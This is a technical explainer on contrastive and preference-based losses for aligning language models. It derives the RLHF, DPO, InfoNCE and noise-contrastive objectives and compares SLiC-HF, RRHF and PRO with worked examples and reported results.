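# Contrastive learning for aligning language models with human preferences

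## Background: preference data, RLHF and contrastive learning

In language model alignment, contrastive learning means training on comparisons between responses. For each prompt, the data contain a response that people preferred and one or more that they rejected, and training adjusts the model to score the preferred response higher. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF, the older method, trains a separate network to predict which responses people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train the language model to produce responses that this network rates highly.

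### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response it picks a token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write it: the probability of each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens, all multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

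$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model, often called the policy. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. No term in the sum is above zero, so an extra token never raises the total, and a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

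Computing this number takes one pass of the prompt and the finished response through the model, which gives the probability of every token in the response. Because the model doesn't have to generate text, training on a fixed set of responses takes little compute.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of the internet. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in correcting this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of those responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

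Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pulls the model towards every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones. SFT also never uses examples of bad responses. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel's criticism that methods relying only on good examples imitate them without learning what people dislike about the alternatives.

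### Preference pairs

Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

Stiennon and colleagues reprint a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he has his first ever date tomorrow. He met the girl at a festival, and they will cycle to the beach. One model's summary describes him as going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asking what to bring. Another model's summary includes the first date, the cycling and his nerves. These summaries are real, but suppose for illustration that a labeller picks the second. The preference pair then consists of the post $x$, the second summary as the preferred response $y^+$ and the first as the rejected response $y^-$.

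The record doesn't show how much better the preferred summary was, why it was preferred, or whether another labeller would have agreed. Labellers often disagree about which of two responses is better. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other at about the same rate.

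### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such noisy choices one needs a model of how people make them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

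The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. The model therefore allows for disagreement between labellers, which should be most common when two responses are similarly good. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, so comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant.

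The Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about people's preferences that can be wrong. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that when behaviour unfolds over many steps, people judge how far each step falls short of the best available one, rather than adding up rewards. Its example is an agent that earns a reward only on reaching a goal. Two attempts that both fail earn the same total, so a Bradley-Terry model on total reward predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either, even if one attempt headed towards the goal and the other away from it. Most work on language models avoids this problem by treating a whole response as a single action with a single reward.

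### The RLHF pipeline

Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues at OpenAI developed the familiar form of RLHF for language models in papers published between 2019 and 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model then produces several responses to each prompt, labellers compare them, and a reward model is trained on the comparisons.

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Its loss for one pair follows directly from Bradley-Terry:

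$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

This loss falls as the preferred response's reward rises above the rejected one's. It is already a contrastive loss, with the reward as the score. Ziegler and colleagues used a version with four responses, in which people chose the best one and the loss compared its reward with the rewards of all four.

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, across 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed each prompt's pairs as a group. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Labellers agreed with one another about 73%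 of the time, so both figures are close to the rate of human agreement.

With the reward model in hand, the last stage trains the language model to earn high rewards without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's distribution over responses differs from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the response and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

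The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it saw in training. Without the penalty, the language model will drift toward responses that the reward model scores too highly, and it will also tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained models to continue stories in a cheerful tone, expected incoherent text without the penalty, since their labellers judged style and the KL term had to keep the writing sensible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still gives the same objective for the same reason, and notes that implementations usually spread the KL penalty over the tokens but give the reward once, at the end of the response.

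Ordinary gradient descent can't optimise this objective directly because the model writes a response by picking discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through those choices. The early papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely, while limiting how far each update can change the model. The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

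This training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs. It takes a lot of compute because the language model, value function, reward model and reference model all have to run, and the language model has to generate text throughout training.

In the summarisation study, labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times larger. At 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap between feedback training and supervised training to the feedback-trained model writing longer summaries.

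### Where contrastive learning comes from

The word "contrastive" comes from work on a different problem, turning an image or a sentence into a vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding, so that similar things get similar vectors. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) credits Hadsell and colleagues (2006) with the basic method of pulling close neighbours together and pushing everything else apart.

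Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) did this for images without human labels in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They made two altered copies of each picture by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies are the matched pair, and the altered copies of every other picture in the batch are the negatives. The loss falls as the vectors of the matched pair become more alike relative to the negatives. In a batch of 8,192 pictures, each pair has 16,382 negatives.

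Two crops from the same picture tend to share their colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues suspected that networks were doing this, and found that adding colour distortion to the cropping made the representations much better. The same problem can arise with text, because a contrastive loss rewards the use of any feature that separates the positives from the negatives, intended or not. If the responses people prefer are mostly the longer ones, a model can learn to favour length.

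To make matched pairs for sentences, Gao and colleagues ran each sentence through the network twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the two vectors slightly different, and that difference was enough. A second version used human-written statements. A statement that follows from a sentence was its match, and one that contradicts it was a "hard" negative, close in wording and topic but wrong. Adding the hard negatives raised the model's correlation with human similarity judgements from 84.9 to 86.2 on the development set of a standard benchmark, where 100 is perfect. A rejected response is also a hard negative, since it answers the same prompt as the preferred one and is often nearly as good.

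### Comparing representations and comparing responses

In the work on images and sentences, the loss compares vectors inside the network, using their similarity as the score. The useful result of training is an encoder, a network that produces good vectors.

Preference training applies the form of the contrastive loss to whole responses. Each response gets one number, such as its log-probability, and the loss compares those numbers. Training changes how likely the model is to write one response rather than another, but the loss doesn't require any two texts to move closer together in an internal space. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) groups these losses as "sequence-level contrastive methods", and they are the ones that matter for alignment with preferences.

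Preference learning and contrastive learning share mathematics as well as vocabulary. Hejna and colleagues show that their preference loss, which they tested on simulated robot arms, is a case of noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical technique. Its score is the summed log-probabilities of a stretch of behaviour. When applied to rankings, the loss becomes InfoNCE, which researchers had already used for learning representations.

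DPO is also a contrastive method, since it raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call its objective a classification loss, while *Playpen* (2025), which trains models through dialogue games, describes DPO as "contrastive learning on offline data". *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) gives stronger evidence than these labels by deriving DPO from a contrastive loss. It starts with an InfoNCE-type loss over any number of scored responses and shows that this becomes exactly the DPO loss when there are only two responses and the data record only which is better. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes a single general loss, a function of the gap between the two log-probabilities, that covers DPO and several competing methods.

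DPO is itself a contrastive method, so "contrastive learning against DPO" compares a family with one of its members. Unlike many related methods, DPO is derived from the KL-penalised objective above. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* points out that the connection between contrastive losses in general and that objective is unclear. DPO's derivation lets it pursue RLHF's goal with the same preference pairs and no separate reward model. This convenience has mattered in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

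It is still worth comparing different contrastive losses on the same pairs, and comparing offline training, where the responses are fixed in advance, with reinforcement learning on responses the model has just generated.

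## How a contrastive loss works

A contrastive loss for language models needs a prompt, a preferred response, at least one rejected response, and a rule for scoring each response. Many versions also have a temperature, a positive number that divides the scores before the loss compares them.

In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, for example, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on both better and worse compromises between two people's views of public places. This produced better compromises than fine-tuning on the good examples alone.

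The score $s$ of a response can be its log-probability, its log-ratio to a reference model, or a reward model's output. The loss has the same form in each case.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

The statistical method behind these losses is older than today's language models. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, wanted to fit a probability distribution using a model that gives each item only a relative weight. Turning weights into probabilities means dividing by their total over every possible item, which is usually infeasible to compute for data such as images. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution, can't skip this step, because if the constant that scales the weights is treated as another parameter, the likelihood rises without limit as the constant grows.

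They turned the problem into classification. Mix the real data with artificial noise from a known distribution, then train a classifier to tell them apart. With equal amounts of each, the classifier's probability that an item $u$ is real is

$$h(u)=\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{model}}(u)-\log p_{\text{noise}}(u)\big)$$

and the loss is the usual one for a two-way classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\text{data}}\big[\log h(u)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\text{noise}}\big[\log(1-h(u))\big]$$

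Suppose an item has probability 0.3 in the data and 0.1 in the noise. In an equal mixture of the two, three out of four copies of the item come from the data, so the best possible classifier outputs 0.75. That output corresponds to odds of three to one, and multiplying the known noise probability by three gives 0.3, the item's probability in the data. Repeating this calculation for every item recovers the data distribution.

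*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the only optimum is the true log-probability. At that optimum, the probabilities add up to one without an explicit constraint. The noise must cover every region where data occur, because the method can't learn about a region without noise samples to compare the data with.

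They also recommend noise that resembles the data. If the two are very different, the classifier can separate them without learning much about either. When the noise matches the data distribution exactly and the model is already normalised, one noise sample per data point gives an error variance twice the theoretical minimum, and ten samples give 1.1 times the minimum.

### InfoNCE

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, replaced the question "is this item real?" with "which of these items is the real one?" Their network learned from speech, among other data, by picking out the true continuation of a recording from a set that also contained randomly chosen alternatives. For a prompt with a preferred response numbered 0 and $K$ rejected responses, the loss, called InfoNCE, is

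$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The loss is small when the preferred response has most of the weight. The 2018 formula has no temperature $\tau$, which is equivalent to setting $\tau$ to 1.

At the optimum, $e^{s/\tau}$ is proportional to the probability of an item given its context, divided by its overall probability. This ratio measures how much more likely the context makes the item. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on the number of negatives. Multiplying every $e^{s/\tau}$ by the same factor leaves the fraction in the loss unchanged, so InfoNCE recovers the ratio only up to an unknown constant, whereas noise-contrastive estimation recovers the probability itself. The InfoNCE loss also gives a lower bound on mutual information,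 a measure of how strongly two things depend on each other.

Preference data don't obviously fit this picture, since a rejected response isn't random noise. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* connects the two by supposing that one response came from an ideal model, the one that best satisfies RLHF's KL-penalised objective, and that the others came from the reference model. The ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response depends only on its reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The probability that a given response came from the ideal model is therefore a softmax over the rewards. At the optimum, the score equals the rescaled reward plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

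### One rejected response

With a single rejected response, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+/\tau}$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)/\tau}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s^+-s^-}{\tau}\right)$$

With one negative, InfoNCE is the logistic loss on the margin. When the scores are rewards and the temperature is 1, it is exactly the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF. That loss is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$, so minimising it fits a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood.

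DPO uses the same calculation, with the log-ratio to the reference model as the score and $\beta$ in place of $1/\tau$. The four-response loss that Ziegler and colleagues used for their reward model is InfoNCE with three negatives. The algebra holds for any scores, but interpreting them as people's hidden rewards requires that people choose roughly according to the Bradley-Terry model.

### The gradient and the temperature

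To see what training does to each response, write the loss as $-s_0/\tau+\log\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$ and differentiate. With $w_k$ for the softmax weight of response $k$,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_0}=-\frac{1-w_0}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{w_j}{\tau}\quad\text{for each rejected } j$$

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it raises the preferred score and lowers each rejected score in proportion to its weight. Rejected responses with high scores therefore get most of the downward push. The upward push on the preferred score equals the total downward push on the rejected scores.

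Take three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the first of them preferred:

| Response | Score | Weight, τ = 1 | Gradient, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.5 | Gradient, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2 | 0.665 | −0.335 | 0.867 | −0.266 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0.245 | +0.245 | 0.117 | +0.235 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0.090 | +0.090 | 0.016 | +0.032 |

The loss is 0.408 at temperature 1 and 0.143 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, the gradient on the score of the rejected response with score 1 is 2.7 times as large as for the one with score 0. At temperature 0.5, it is 7.4 times as large.

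A low temperature also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks the response with score 0 as preferred. At temperature 1, the loss pushes that response's score up 2.7 times as hard as it would have pushed up the score of the response with score 2 under the correct label. At temperature 0.5, it pushes 7.4 times as hard.

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive how the loss behaves at extreme temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, only the highest-scoring negative affects the loss, and only while it outscores the preferred item. As the temperature grows very large, the loss pushes all negatives' scores down equally. Neither extreme worked well for their image encoders. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a classifier using the learned vectors was 51.8% accurate at temperature 0.07, 56.4% at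 0.3 and 48.3% at 1. It was 39.3% accurate when the loss pushed all negatives equally.

That last figure rose to 55.7% when Wang and Liu still pushed all negatives away equally but used only the most similar images as negatives. Most of the benefit seems to come from concentrating on hard negatives, whether the softmax does it or someone selects them beforehand. The temperatures don't carry over to language models, because the scores in these image experiments were similarities between −1 and 1, and log-probabilities have a far wider range.

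With only one rejected response per pair, the temperature can't shift weight among negatives and only changes how much each pair counts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) writes DPO's gradient with a single weight that scales both the increase in the preferred response's log-probability and the decrease in the rejected one's. For the logistic loss, that weight is proportional to $\sigma(-m/\tau)$, where $m$ is the margin. At temperature 1, this factor is 0.731 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by one point and 0.047 for a pair it ranks correctly by three points. So even ordinary pairwise training concentrates on hard cases, by giving more weight to the pairs the model ranks worse.

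### Hard negatives

An experiment on speech shows why the difficulty of the negatives matters. When van den Oord and colleagues drew negatives only from other recordings, by a mix of speakers, a simple classifier on the learned vectors identified speech sounds with 57.3% accuracy. Adding negatives from the same recording raised this to 64.6%. Presumably the network could reject many negatives from other recordings by voice alone, much as an image network can match two crops by colour.

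Similar results exist for language models. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) trained Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, with repeated rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The preferred response was always correct, and harder rejected responses produced a better final model. In a separate test on general instructions, the team made the rejected responses harder by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's writing is and is unrelated to $\tau$. This improved performance at first, but at much lower temperatures the responses became too similar to one another and performance fell.

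*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses an automatic verifier to select hard negatives. A base model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and the verifier grades their errors. Each training pair contains a correct, coherent solution and a hard negative. The loss weights each pair separately, and a setting between 0 and 1 can move the weights closer to equal.

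Training on hard negatives suits mathematics because a wrong answer is wrong however convincing it looks. In matters of taste, the hardest negative may be a response that many people would have preferred, which research on representation learning calls a false negative. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a trade-off in which a low temperature separates items well but tolerates false negatives poorly, while a high temperature tolerates them better but separates items less well. I expect the same trade-off with preference pairs, where close calls are both the most informative examples and the most likely to be mislabeled.

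### Hinge, logistic and squared losses

The logistic function is only one way to turn a margin into a loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as two-way classification and borrow the standard losses from that field. If $m$ is now the margin between log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$, three well-known methods differ only in the function they apply to it:

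- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) has a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, leaving aside an extra supervised term in the original method.
- DPO has the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$.
- IPO (identity preference optimisation) has a squared loss, $(m-1)^2$.

The slopes of these functions show how strongly each loss pushes the margin up. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

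| Margin | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | −6 |

The hinge loss stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 1. The squared loss also has its minimum at 1, but it pulls larger margins back down. The logistic loss pushes less as the margin grows but never stops. The target margin can also differ between pairs. *AMaPO* (2025) describes how *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* sets it for each pair from the difference between the two responses' rewards.

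The logistic loss can push a response's probability too high when preferences are unanimous. Tang and colleagues revisit an example with three responses, where the first always beats the other two and the second always beats the third. DPO keeps raising the first response's probability, even though the reference model is meant to restrain it, while the hinge and squared losses limit the increase. They add that real preferences are almost never unanimous, but a dataset can still hide people's disagreement. If 73% of labellers prefer one response and the data include all their votes, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of about 1. If the data include only one vote for that pair, they don't show the disagreement, and a large enough model can keep widening the margin.

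The losses also recover different quantities. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss recovers their hidden rewards up to a constant. The squared loss recovers the probability that a response beats a typical alternative, also up to a constant, without assuming anything about how people choose. *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes not relying on Bradley-Terry as a potential advantage of both IPO and SLiC.

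In practice, different losses have performed similarly. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with six losses and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Every loss reached a similar peak, at a similar distance from the reference model, before further training made the summaries worse. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and nearer 10 for most of the others. They explain this by noting that, close to the reference model, any smooth loss behaves like a squared one with a rescaled $\beta$. By that approximation the logistic loss needs a $\beta$ only twice as large as the squared loss does, so it predicts the direction of the difference but underestimates its size. Even so, comparing two losses at the same $\beta$ mostly shows how strongly each one keeps the model close to the reference model.

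Temperature also links the logistic and hinge losses. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO, a logistic method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token. As SimPO's $\beta$ grows, which is the same as lowering the temperature, the smooth weight on each pair approaches 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it, which is the gradient of a hinge loss. In one of the paper's runs, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. The hinge version matched SimPO with a large $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but its results depended heavily on the cut-off.

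### Relative and absolute losses

All three shapes are relative losses, meaning they depend only on the difference between scores. For example, the logistic loss is 0.313 for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of −8 and −9. Because all three share this property, the general loss in *Unintentional Unalignment* can cover them.

An absolute loss, such as noise-contrastive estimation, compares each score with a fixed point. In noise-contrastive estimation, the score is the log-ratio between the model and noise probabilities, and the fixed point is zero when there are equal amounts of data and noise. If the real item scores 2 and the noise item scores 1, the loss is 1.44. Lowering both scores by 10, to −8 and −9, raises the loss to about 8 because the real item is now classified as noise. Supervised fine-tuning is also absolute, since it raises the log-probability of a good response regardless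 of what happens to the alternatives.

An absolute loss needs a meaningful fixed point, which is difficult to find. Comparing two responses doesn't provide one, because the better response might still be terrible. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* uses the reference model as the fixed point for its absolute loss, NCA, so a score of zero means the response is exactly as likely as it was before training.

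Relative losses avoid this problem because they don't constrain the overall level of the scores. When the scores are log-probabilities, however, the loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose training moves the preferred response from −40 to −45 and the rejected one from −41 to −50. The margin grows from 1 to 5 and the logistic loss falls from 0.313 to 0.007, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response.

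## Losses that rank responses by their likelihood

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups trained language models with contrastive losses that scored each response by the model's own log-probability for it. These scores don't require a reference model, so training can take much less memory than PPO. However, the losses only compare responses, so they don't by themselves keep the preferred response likely. Each of these methods also has a supervised fine-tuning term, and some work badly without it.

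### From summarisation to human preferences

The approach came from research on summarisation. Ordinary supervised training teaches a model to reproduce a reference summary but, as *BRIDO* (2025) points out, doesn't teach it which of two imperfect summaries is better. *BRIO* (2022) ranked several candidate summaries by their similarity to the reference and trained the model to give the higher-ranked ones higher log-probabilities. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) introduced SLiC, which works similarly.

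Similarity to a reference can't reward a summary for being better than the reference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, therefore ranked summaries by human preference instead. Their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first part is a hinge loss with a target margin of $\delta$. With $\delta=1$, the value used in the experiments, the loss reaches zero once the preferred summary is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The original SLiC used a margin of 10 in its final experiments, which requires a ratio of about 22,000. The last part is the fine-tuning term, where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a summary to imitate and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

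Zhao and colleagues used the Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' study and its 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by various models. The simpler version of their method trains directly on those comparisons. In the other version, the fine-tuned model generates eight new summaries of each post. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, then picks the better of two summaries at a time in a knockout tournament, which produces seven preference pairs.

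The experiments used a 770-million-parameter model. According to the ranking model, its summaries beat the human-written references 45% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples raised this to 65%, and contrastive training on the ranked samples raised it to about 86%. The ranking model had also chosen the training pairs, so these win rates weren't an independent evaluation. But people who were shown four summaries of each of 100 posts also preferred the contrastive model. They chose its summary as the best 73% of the time, compared with 5% for the model fine-tuned on the best samples.

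People also preferred these summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter RLHF model, by 66% to 34%. The contrastive model's summaries were longer (37 words versus 33), and Zhao and colleagues report that, controlling for length, the two models did about equally well.

Training directly on the human comparisons was less stable. The summaries kept getting longer even as the ranking loss fell. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, which beat the references 83% of the time. But its summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 24 after ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect the instability came from training on text that other models had written.

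### Averaging over length

SLiC-HF compares total log-probabilities, which favour short responses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, divided the total by the number of tokens, and the later methods PRO and CLHA use the same average:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a 20-token response has a total log-probability of −30 and a 60-token response has one of −72. The short response ranks higher by total, but the long one ranks higher by average per token, with −1.2 against −1.5. *BRIDO* allows a compromise by dividing the total by the length raised to an adjustable power, where a power of zero gives the total and a power of one gives the average.

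Averaging makes long and short responses comparable, but the average no longer measures how likely the model is to write a response. In the example, the model is still about $10^{18}$ times more likely to write the short response than the long one. A model can therefore rank two responses correctly by their averages without becoming more likely to write the better one. Averaging also divides the gradient by the length, so a given gradient on the score changes each token's log-probability less in a long response than in a short one.

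The average isn't a good measure of quality before training, either. Yuan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared pairs of responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, gave the preferred response a higher average in only 45% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. PPO barely changed this, to 46%, even though it raised the scores that a reward model gave to the model's own responses. RRHF raised it to 62%, while the reward model that supplied RRHF's training rankings picked the preferred response in 68% of pairs.

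### Ranking more than two responses

For most of its experiments, RRHF used six responses per prompt, combining the two in the dataset with four samples from the model before training. A reward model gave each a reward $r$, and the ranking loss compared every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;s_i-s_j)$$

Here $i$ is the worse response in each pair, so the loss is positive only when the model scores the worse response higher. Six responses give 15 pairs. BRIO's version has a target margin that grows with the distance between two responses in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time.

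PRO, short for preference ranking optimisation, treats the ranking as a series of choices. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, number the responses from best to worst and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{s_i}}$$

The first term of PRO's ranking loss is InfoNCE with the best response as the positive and all the others as negatives. The next term removes the best response and compares the second-best with the rest, and so on down the list. For three responses with average log-probabilities of −1.0, −1.2 and −1.5, listed from most to least preferred, the terms are 0.886 and 0.554, which add up to 1.440. Reversing the order of preference would raise the loss to 2.184. With only two responses, the ranking loss is the logistic loss on their margin.

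This formula treats a response that is almost as good as the best one the same as a terrible one. Song and colleagues correct for this with a reward model. They divide each rejected response's score by its own temperature, which is one over the gap between its reward and that of the better response it is compared with. A small gap gives a high temperature, so the loss hardly lowers the score of a response that is nearly as good. For a single pair, this is equivalent to multiplying the margin by the reward gap before applying the logistic loss.

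Song and colleagues argue that RRHF's pairwise comparisons miss information in the ranking as a whole, but their experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from separating the best response from the others. They trained LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF with a third response from ChatGPT for each prompt, and scored the results from 0 to 100 with a second reward model. Training with the full loss scored 67.97, and training with only its first term, which makes just this separation, scored 67.75. When the third response came from Alpaca, the scores were 58.72 and 58.11.

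*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) trains on NDCG, a measure from search-engine research that gives the most weight to the top of a ranking. The paper reports consistent improvements over existing pairwise and listwise methods. A reward model supplied the rankings, so the improvements depend partly on how well that model reflects people's preferences.

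### The fine-tuning term

The three earlier methods use supervised fine-tuning in slightly different ways. In SLiC-HF, the model imitates either the reference summary or the best of its own samples, and the choice made little difference. Zhao and colleagues describe this fine-tuning term as a substitute for the KL penalty in RLHF that doesn't require a second copy of the network. The two had performed similarly in the original SLiC experiments.

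RRHF trains the model to imitate the response with the highest reward, and adds this imitation loss to the ranking loss with equal weight. Making the ranking loss 10 or 100 times heavier gave worse results in early tests. Removing the ranking loss also gave worse results. The reward model gave Alpaca an average reward of −1.18 before training, −1.14 after fine-tuning on the best responses alone, and −1.03 after training with both losses.

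PRO also includes a fine-tuning term that trains the model to imitate the best response. The term's weight rises from 0.05 for two responses to 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five. Song and colleagues tested PRO without this term, without the reward-based temperature, and without both. They measured reward and BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a response shares with a reference response.

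| Version of PRO | Reward, original pairs | BLEU, original pairs | Reward, ChatGPT response added | BLEU, ChatGPT response added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.35 | 21.54 | 67.97 | 23.07 |
| No fine-tuning term | 53.25 | 9.85 | 67.84 | 21.84 |
| No reward-based temperature | 55.04 | 21.41 | 68.40 | 22.98 |
| Neither | 46.17 | 5.14 | 43.16 | 6.25 |

Without the fine-tuning term or the temperature, the model's text deteriorates badly. The fine-tuning term keeps the probability of the best response from falling, which the ranking loss alone doesn't do. Song and colleagues think the temperature helps by preventing the loss from penalizing responses that are nearly as good as the preferred one.

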